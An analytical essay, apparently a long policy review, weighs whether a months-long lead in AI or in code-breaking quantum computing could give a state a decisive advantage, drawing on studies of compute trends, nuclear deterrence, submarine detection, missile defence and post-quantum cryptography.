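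His main evidence is falling costs. Training a model at the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. The price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He also cites DeepSeek, which reported training a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for $6 million when American companies were spending about $100 million. He notes, however, that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

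The compute needed for a given AI capability is falling, which helps a country with fewer chips. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, one has it falling to a third each year and another to a tenth. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could then match the leader's current capability in about two years on the slower estimate, or one year on the faster. This agrees well with Astral Codex Ten's rule that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. The leader also advances during that time, so this trend alone keeps the gap steady.

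The calculation also assumes that the rival knows the leader's methods, so the leader's advantage comes only from its chips. A country with ten times the compute then stays ten times ahead in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), and faster progress reduces the number of months by which the rival lags. A compute advantage of this size could not produce the ratio of 128 in the earlier example. To reach that ratio, the leader would have to find better methods and keep them secret. A runaway lead therefore depends more on secrecy than on the speed of progress.

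AI companies have not kept secrets well. Their researchers publish papers and take what they have learned to new jobs. Contracts can protect particular secrets but not general know-how. By Abiri's account, 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and a third of workers with AI skills and one to five years' experience had changed jobs within a year. About two-thirds of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) released in 2023 were openly available. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March of that year, outsiders soon built many other models from it.

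A rival can also copy the model. Distillation trains the rival's model on the stronger model's answers, which any paying customer can collect. Theft gives the rival the actual weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale on which only the fifth level protects a developer from the top-priority operations of a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at levels two to three and doubt that the companies could reach level four with a few months' effort.

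Stealing the leader's model helps a rival less than it may seem. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, which is a serious handicap if the copies are meant to do research. A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly when AI progress is accelerating. If capability doubles every month, a model stolen three months ago is an eighth as capable as the leader's current one, so the rival would have to keep stealing. Copied methods may also work less well at a smaller scale. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues finds that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones.

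A leader could keep its best models for internal use so that customers could not distil them. But it would lose sales revenue that could buy more chips, and it would hear less from outside researchers. Burtsev compares three isolated laboratories with three that share their advances. The gaps between the isolated laboratories widen because each builds mainly on its own gains. The laboratories that share sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone, and they get from AGI to superintelligence in under three years, compared with about six for the isolated group. Burtsev assumed the strength of the sharing effect rather than measuring it. Even so, a government that wants both a large lead and the fastest possible progress faces an awkward choice, because the secrecy that protects the lead may slow progress.

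Abiri's evidence comes from the years before AI did much AI research, so it cannot rule out a runaway lead later. Some of the convergence he reports between American and Chinese models is on tests where both were near the maximum score, so the gap in scores would close whether or not the gap in ability did. His claim that leads so far have lasted months rather than decades is better supported. He also concedes that sacrificing safety for a lead might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits.

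### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring such benefits. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. Perhaps a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, whereas people who want to race tend to assume that at some level AI will defeat anyone whose AI is even one level weaker. Very advanced AI might easily overpower today's armies and computer networks but not those of a rival whose AI is nearly as good.

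Their objection is strong if progress is gradual, but much weaker in an intelligence explosion, because a short lag could span many levels. If each generation of AI takes seven months to build, a rival seven months behind is one generation behind. If a generation takes two weeks, the same rival is about 15 behind, the gap they accept might be decisive. Ord similarly warns that AI research by AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, by widening the gap with a rival only a few months behind.

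Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it an open question whether better algorithms might produce large leads. They add that catching up is generally easier than advancing the frontier, since each further gain in capability takes more compute and data than the last. The blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that a project that improves itself pulls away from the others only if self-improvement is the fastest way to make progress. If learning from everyone else is faster, a project that does so may beat one that works alone.

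A leader must also turn capability into power before its rival catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and that robotics has progressed slowly, so superior AI may not quickly produce more of them. Cunningham and colleagues think that progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in all fields. A country could then be years ahead in writing software but barely ahead in building aircraft. Cyberattacks are an exception because they consist of software, which a leader could use at once.

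### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead could also become permanent through economic growth. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that a country with self-expanding AI and robotics could outgrow the rest of the world without fighting anyone. Economies normally grow slowly in part because nobody can manufacture more workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, including building more robots, chip factories and power stations, a country could use its output to make more workers, and its economy could grow as fast as it could build.

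If a country with a quarter of the world's output doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would have about 90 per cent of the total after five years. But that assumes the others never get the technology behind this growth. If they got it two years later and then grew just as fast, the leader's share would settle at about 56 per cent. That would be an immense gain, but the rest of the world would still have a large economy. To keep increasing its share after that, the leader would need growth that kept accelerating, or some way to stop others from using the technology.

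Cunningham and colleagues include a version of this process in their model. More capable AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. They show that this could sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. But they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop because it depends on the physical economy.

For a country to outgrow everyone else, robots would have to do physical work about as well as people and quickly build more robots. The country would need enough energy, land and minerals to sustain that growth, and would have to import what it lacks from countries that might not want to sell. Its citizens would also have to tolerate the construction. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

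To illustrate how much such limits matter, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of AGI and that compute grows by about a quarter each year. If a country has eight times the compute it needs when it reaches AGI, hardware does not hold it back in his slower scenario. If it has only twice what it needs, hardware delays superintelligence, and if it has three-quarters, hardware delays AGI as well. These numbers are all assumptions, but a leader's software could clearly advance faster than the hardware it can build.

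The economic route has hardly begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. They may be badly wrong, given how quickly the technology is changing. But an economy that doubled every year would need so many mines, factories and power stations that other governments could hardly miss them, and those governments would have more time to respond than to a breakthrough inside a laboratory.

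## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give a leading country little more power over a nuclear-armed laggard than the United States has over North Korea ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, a minuscule economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads, yet the United States has failed to stop its weapons programme and would take an enormous risk by invading. As Fearon mentions, North Korea could also devastate Seoul with conventional missiles, so nuclear weapons are not its only deterrent.

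Such a state relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The size of its arsenal matters less than whether part of it would survive. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, compared the main arsenals while discussing their *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and deterrence on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The United States spreads its weapons across submarines, underground silos and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can leave their bases and hide.

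Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Even a country losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, and the country that cares more about the outcome can bid higher. Deterrence therefore works better when a government's survival or core territory is at stake than when marginal territory is. Both sides may also bid too high.

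Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, expects superintelligence to remove this protection. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes his scenario, in which sensors find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether he is right.

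*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and let its holder impose its will on rivals. Only a strategic monopoly would give a state a decisive strategic advantage over other nuclear powers.

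### How reliable a disarming attack would have to be

A country could try to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could try to stop the rival from ordering a launch, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. It would probably combine all three.

If the rival has 1,000 warheads and the attack destroys 90 per cent of them, 100 remain. If missile defences have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of these, five would still arrive on average. The table shows what better performance would achieve, assuming each interception succeeds or fails independently.

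| Warheads that survive the attack | Chance of stopping each one | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even if an attack destroyed 99 per cent of the arsenal and defences stopped 99 per cent of the rest, the attacker would still have about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The attacker would also have to trust those percentages without a rehearsal. The calculation assumes that interceptions fail independently, but a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool many. The average number of warheads that get through could still be five, but the bad outcomes would be much worse.

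Strategists disagree about whether the risk of a few warheads getting through in retaliation is enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think an attack is pointless unless it is nearly certain to disarm the enemy. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If leaders reason that way, AI could strengthen their threats long before it made a disarming attack safe. Those threats might still fail, because few demands are worth two cities to the country making them, and a country facing subjection may accept almost any loss to resist.

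### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Navies mostly listen for submarines because seawater blocks radar, but modern submarines are quieter than the ocean around them. They are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects wakes on the surface. Quantum sensors might eventually add to these. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines these sensors found.

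Winter-Levy doubts that tracking submarines with underwater drones and sensors would give an attacker the certainty it needs. Underwater drones can't operate for long and have limited ways to communicate covertly, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam signals or broadcast recordings of submarines to create false targets. Because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, a single one that escaped could ruin the attack. If a rival had ten at sea and the attacker could track each with 95 per cent probability, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one escaped.

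Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed recent case for the opposing view. He proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, and other satellites that measure depth with pulses of light and could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres. Radar detects wakes only in certain conditions, and the light pulses would need clear weather. Pimpale accepts that both methods would reveal positions only temporarily, so underwater drones would still have to track the submarines continuously. His plan therefore depends on the drones overcoming the limits that Winter-Levy describes. He expects AI research to make the drones significantly more autonomous, but autonomy alone would not extend their battery life or let them report home undetected.

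From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough for a disarming strike. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Tom Stefanick, whose technical assessment Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. If submarines did become easy to detect in the oceans, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces.

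AI could help more in finding missiles carried on trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures for training a system to recognize them. The system would only have to narrow down where each truck might be. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards that whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area takes fewer weapons.

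A country that had fallen behind in AI could respond cheaply by putting netting over roads, building decoy missile trucks, and keeping the real ones in tunnels or driving them faster. In a crisis, it could also attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage. None of this requires frontier AI, although AI could improve the deception. The attacker would have to see through every trick and destroy all the trucks at about the same time as the submarines and silos.

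### Near-perfect missile defence

A missile from Russia or China would reach the United States in less than 30 minutes, travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The defender must detect the launch, distinguish warheads from decoys with similar radar and heat signatures, predict the warheads' paths and hit them. American defences would probably stop a single missile and fail against a barrage. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that a system could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's arsenal, but definitely not Russia's.

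AI could distinguish warheads from decoys faster and help design lighter interceptors. But it would have to be trained on data about enemy decoys, and the enemy can hide the decoys or stage misleading tests to corrupt that data.

Pimpale thinks cost is the main obstacle to missile defence, and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. He expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s for the country that leads. He argues that missile defence would make sense if the leader's interceptors cost $100,000 while the laggard's missiles still cost $1 million. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

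However, a tenfold saving would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. Even the tenfold saving is ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence, which comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend between about half and 70 per cent of their budgets on research and development, sales and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects large savings there, because the price of components includes a lot of design and testing. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. But his forecast assumes no progress in robotics, so people would still do the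 welding and assembly.

The laggard could also add cheap decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. If necessary, it could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles to a target. Fearon points out that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, and hide them in advance. A perfect missile shield would give states a strong reason to do this, so it would be unlikely to make the country behind it feel safe.

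### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker could try to prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Aircraft can also serve as command posts.

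Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear deterrence, and the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably need lasting access to a rival's most closely guarded networks, and discovery of the intrusion could start a war. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real target, so it would have to rely on a model built from incomplete intelligence. The defender could disconnect its systems from outside networks. Where radio links are unavoidable, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with random codes on paper.

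A successful cyberattack would also only delay retaliation unless the attacker then destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

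Delay could matter a great deal for missiles in silos, whose locations are known. Some states plan to fire before incoming warheads land, and Pimpale thinks attackers could use software flaws found by AI to confuse or slow those states' warning systems. Missiles fired from submarines on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving little time to recover from the disruption. Delay matters less for retaliation from submarines, whose captains can fire hours or days later.

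Some protective measures create new dangers. Trucks carrying missiles crash more often when they drive faster. Officers with authority to launch without orders from the capital are harder for an enemy to disable, but also harder for their own government to restrain. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to launch in a crisis. They add that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to let machines decide whether to launch. An AI lead could thus make nuclear war more likely without giving the leading state any control.

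### A weapon nobody has imagined

Superintelligence might also find methods that people cannot yet describe. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats it as possible that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

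Fearon replies that some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. A war between great powers depends on too many unrecorded facts for anyone to predict its course. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that merging the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable even for a quantum computer. Winter-Levy doubts that he himself would go so far. One reason for caution is that proving no computer can solve every version of a problem does not show that a computer would fail on the version an attacker faces. An AI that could watch every road also would not need to predict the general's route.

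The gorilla comparison shows that nobody can prove a deterrent will survive superintelligence, so a government that put the chance of failure at zero would be overconfident. But not knowing a technology's limits is no evidence that it will reach a particular capability, let alone within the few months that one country is ahead. To overpower gorillas, people needed not just intelligence but weapons and tools, which took many generations to develop.

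The comparison also undermines the case for racing. If people cannot judge what a superintelligence could do to a submarine fleet, they also cannot judge the danger it would pose to those who own the superintelligence. Fearon argues that if we are free to imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, the rational policy would be to stop all work on superintelligence everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to acquire such capabilities would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

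### Months or years

Winter-Levy argues that the answer depends on whether AI progress produces a usable advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, that state faces a window of vulnerability.

The satellites, drones and interceptors Pimpale describes would take years to build, and everyone could see them being built. He thinks the laggard would still struggle to respond, because each new silo might cost more than the weapon the leader needs to counter it. The laggard could try to negotiate limits, though the leader would have little reason to agree, or it could try to disrupt the leader's AI programme before the gap grew too wide. But Pimpale's argument requires a lead that lasts long enough to build and launch all this equipment, so it offers little support for Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead of months would be enough.

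Software could make a rival's nuclear forces vulnerable much sooner. Rivals would see no warning if the leader suddenly became better at interpreting intelligence it already collects, or if it developed new cyber tools. A lead of months therefore threatens mobile launchers and communications most, and submarines least. Such a short lead is less dangerous to the United States than to China, because the United States has no nuclear missiles on trucks and its submarines sail directly into two oceans. Contrary to Bessent's warning, the submarines that the United States has already bought would probably protect it even if China pulled far ahead in AI, as long as China could not track them all.

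The leading country's own armed forces would also slow it down. They would have to test a new tool, rewrite their plans, train people and decide who may use it. Fearon adds that putting even a brilliant design for a drone swarm into use takes factories and thousands of small decisions, in organisations whose members want different things. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, assumes that major armed forces will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. This is only an assumption, and AI or the pressure of a war might shorten some of the work.

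Hurried adoption of AI would be hardest for a disarming strike, because the first real test would be the attack itself. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. A president who believed it would still have to order hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches based on it. The United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons and the danger of retaliation was far smaller.

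Pimpale thinks accurate missiles with small warheads could weaken this reluctance by reducing the expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That might remove a moral obstacle, but it would not make the location data more certain. A smaller warhead must also land closer to a moving truck to destroy it.

### Power short of disarmament

A country could gain a great deal from AI without affecting its rival's nuclear weapons. Early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance. Fearon expects AI to bring similar gains, mainly through better targeting and cyberattacks. China might use AI to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could reduce that danger by dispersing conventional missiles among submarines, trucks and bombers, but doing so would take time.

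He guesses that once both sides have such AI, it will favour the defender, because attackers expose themselves when they cross ground. Cyberattacks might discourage wars, since a commander who suspects an enemy has penetrated his systems cannot be sure his plan will work. One-sided superiority would be more dangerous. A country that could clear every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its enemy's communications would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

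Using AI to make decisions faster would help in battle but would do less to overcome nuclear deterrence, because weapons that can survive an attack do not have to be fired quickly. In a crisis, faster decisions could leave leaders on both sides too little time to realise that they had misread each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues classify a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure as subnuclear. But a nuclear power whose electricity, water and hospitals all failed at once might respond as it would to a nuclear attack, and the attacker would have to consider that risk before using the weapon.

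Economic superiority has a poor record of coercing nuclear powers. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they still cannot make it give in on the issues that matter most to it. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear-armed opponents extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". An AI leader might run better campaigns, but the target could still respond to the most serious demands by raising the risk of nuclear war.

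Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a state with military dominance below the nuclear level could defeat or coerce them without needing a disarming strike. The United States has promised to protect Japan, but that protection depends on whether the American government would risk its own cities for Japanese ones. Brazil has no nuclear weapons and no comparable guarantee, so an AI lead could give control over Brazil much more easily than over the United States or China.

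## What a lead in quantum technology would give

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has urged Congress to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. In the recommendation, reprinted in its staff paper *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici, 2025), the commission warns that an early lead in code-breaking quantum computing could have "irreversible strategic consequences". It presumes that China is racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and thinks China is probably hiding its best work, but it does not claim to know how close China is. These assumptions may be prudent for planning, but they are not evidence of a Chinese lead.

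The warning concerns only quantum computing, where the United States has a small lead or none. China is well ahead in quantum communication, and specialists disagree about who leads in quantum sensing.

### How a quantum computer would break a key

In RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, the user publishes a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published number, but reading the message requires the primes. In RSA-2048, the usual benchmark, the published number has 617 decimal digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find the two primes in a reasonable time.

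In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers by searching for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 21 and record the remainders. They are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then 2 again, so the pattern repeats every six steps. Half of six is three, and 2 to the third power is 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7, which shares the factor 7 with 21, and 9, which shares the factor 3. Those are the two prime factors of 21. If a starting number does not work, one tries another.

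The pattern for a 617-digit number can be so long that no ordinary computer could step through it. A quantum computer can hold a vast number of steps in superposition, a combination of many possible values, and calculate all their remainders together. Reading out the result at that point would give only one random remainder, so Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere like overlapping waves, which cancels out most of the useless answers. The machine then probably returns a number that an ordinary computer can use to work out the pattern's length.

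A variant of Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption, whose shorter keys protect much web traffic. Neither version breaks symmetric ciphers such as AES, which encrypt most of the data once two computers share a key. But the computers often use public-key encryption to agree on that key, so an eavesdropper who breaks the public-key encryption can recover the key and read the data.

### What error correction costs

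Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are fragile, and designers typically assume about one error per thousand operations. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 encryption requires a rate of no more than about two errors per ten billion operations. Engineers therefore spread one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones, which the machine repeatedly checks for errors without reading the data they hold. A logical qubit can take hundreds of physical qubits, and this overhead accounts for most of the size of a code-breaking machine.

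Estimates of that size have fallen fast. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) put it at 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut this at least twentyfold while assuming the same hardware. Three groups with commercial ties have since published lower figures. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that uses denser error-correcting codes and needs fewer than 100,000 qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers hold and move. The lowest qubit count for a run of a few days comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at the French company Alice & Bob.

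| Published | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time to break one RSA-2048 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits, faster version | 610,530 | 1.25 hours |

The fall between 2019 and 2025 came from better methods. Earlier designs kept whole 2,048-bit numbers in the quantum computer's working memory. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces. This reduced the number of logical qubits sixfold but took about 1,000 times as many of the most demanding operations. Gidney eliminated most of those extra operations and packed idle qubits more tightly.

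The later figures also depend on hardware that does not yet exist. Cat qubits are designed to make one of their two kinds of error, the bit-flip, very rare. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a qubit goes about 100 years without one. Alice & Bob's researchers have reported an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If the time were about an hour, the machine would still need only about 45,000 qubits. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut* (2026) points out that the fall from 20 million qubits compares different designs, not successive generations of one processor, and that Alice & Bob has an interest in promoting its own approach.

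*Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) repeats such calculations with error rates that superconducting machines have achieved. The range with a 90 per cent probability of containing the true requirement then spans a factor of about 40, and its midpoint is several times the conventional figure. Planners who rely on the lowest published number may therefore expect a code-breaking machine too soon, though this is safer for a defender than expecting it too late.

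### The machines of late 2026

IBM calls its 120-qubit Nighthawk its most powerful quantum processor. The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* reports that by November 2026 the company had run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard" operations, the kind that require the most resources under error correction. The US Energy Department wants 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. A single run of the cat-qubit design needs 1,433 logical qubits and about 760 million hard operations, several thousand times as many operations as the 2028 target.

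Progress on reliability has been more impressive. In October 2026 the company Quantinuum stored information on its 98-qubit Helios machine with about five errors per million correction cycles, using up to 37 physical qubits per logical qubit. Errors fell about twelvefold with each increase in the size of the code. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* reports that, from this trend, Quantinuum projects that 30,000 physical qubits could support 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. At that ratio, the roughly 1,400 logical qubits in Gidney's design would need about 420,000 physical qubits. However, the record is for storing information, and a simple operation between two logical qubits produced about ten times as many errors.

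Researchers have trapped a larger collection of qubits, 6,100 atoms in one array, but have not yet computed with it. Cain and colleagues think a suitable atomic machine could eventually be built from methods that already work separately. However, their smallest designs, with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, would take years to break one RSA-2048 key.

China is level with the United States in quantum computing or close behind it. Its Zuchongzhi-3 processor has 105 qubits, as many as Google's Willow. Federici notes that most Chinese results lack independent replication and that Chinese machines rely heavily on imported components. A 2025 list of 80 leading quantum computing companies included only two Chinese firms. *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, nevertheless puts China near parity in both computing and sensing. Like China, the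 United States depends on foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones for some of its lasers and specialised materials.

### Recorded messages and Mosca's inequality

A future quantum computer puts today's encrypted messages at risk, because an eavesdropper can record them now and wait for a machine that can decrypt them. Security specialists call this practice "harvest now, decrypt later", and Federici says China is already doing it.

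The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the risk to encrypted secrets as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years it will take to replace the old encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break that encryption. Some secrets are exposed if x + y > z.

Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for 10 years, and it needs 7 years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption. Suppose also that in 12 years a rival will have a quantum computer that can break the ministry's current encryption. Messages the ministry sends today are safe, because they need to stay secret only until year 10. But a message sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 17, and the rival can read it from year 12. All sensitive messages sent between years 2 and 7 are exposed in this way. Finishing the migration in two years would remove the exposure,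 even if the rival's progress did not change.

The defender can do little about z and may not know its value, because a rival could build the machine in secret. Published research may also become a poorer guide to it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimates that a superconducting machine with fewer than half a million qubits could break an elliptic-curve key in minutes. The researchers, most of them at Google, think the field is now advanced enough that details could help attackers, so they withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they have them.

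### A defence that needs no quantum computer

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers. It replaces factoring and similar problems with ones that nobody knows how to solve efficiently with a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and any country can use them. Babbush and colleagues report that post-quantum methods already protect some internet traffic.

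A country can therefore be far behind in quantum computing and still deny the leader most of the benefit. This is the main weakness in the analogy with AI, because no comparable public standard would protect a laggard from a rival's superior AI. A commission convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes the same effect from the attacker's side. In its report, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), the commission warns that American intelligence could suffer both from rivals who can decrypt US messages and from rivals whose own post-quantum encryption keeps the United States out.

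Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind the new encryption are hard to solve, and in 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method that NIST was still considering. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid schemes during the transition, which combine old and new encryption so that an attacker must defeat both. New encryption cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied in their old encrypted form, so the commission is right about irreversible consequences in this narrow sense.

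Migration is also slow. Replacing an established internet protocol generally takes more than a decade, according to a National Academies study (described in Inside Quantum Technology: *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering & Medicine Recommends New Cryptography Now*). The US National Security Agency (NSA) expects national security systems to complete the change by 2035. If an office still used the old encryption in 2034 for secrets that must last ten years, any code-breaking machine built before 2044 could expose them. CSIS thinks quantum computers could break current encryption "perhaps as early as the end of the decade" (quoted in Livesay, 2025, *CSIS encourages Trump to double down on federal post-quantum cryptography efforts*). GAO, the US government's audit office, has had to recommend that the National Cyber Director lead coordination of the national strategy.

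Digital signatures also need replacing. They let a computer check that an update comes from the software's maker, and someone who broke the maker's key could forge the signature. Attackers can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, but they gain nothing by storing signatures if computers stop trusting the old keys before a quantum computer can break them. That change is harder to make in satellites, weapons and industrial equipment built to run for decades.

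Giordano (2026) reaches a similar judgement in *Quantum Technologies, Part Two*, an essay for the US National Defense University that presents his own views, not the university's. He sees the "cryptographic transition gap" as perhaps the most important quantum risk over the next 5 to 15 years, and failure to adapt in time as a more realistic worry than quantum technology changing everything. This implies that the country in most danger is the last one to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption, not necessarily the one with the weakest quantum computers.

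### What a codebreaking lead is worth

The best precedent is Ultra, the intelligence Britain obtained in the Second World War by breaking high-level enemy ciphers, especially those produced by the German Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians had broken earlier versions of Enigma and passed their methods to Britain and France in 1939. The Allies often learned from Ultra where German submarines were waiting, so convoys could sail around them.

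The advantage Ultra gave depended on secrecy. Before attacking a target that Ultra had revealed, the British often sent an aircraft to be seen flying over it, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it. Sometimes the British could not act on the intelligence without giving away its source. Intelligence was also no substitute for military strength. In May 1941 the Allied commander on Crete had detailed warning of the German airborne landing and still lost the island.

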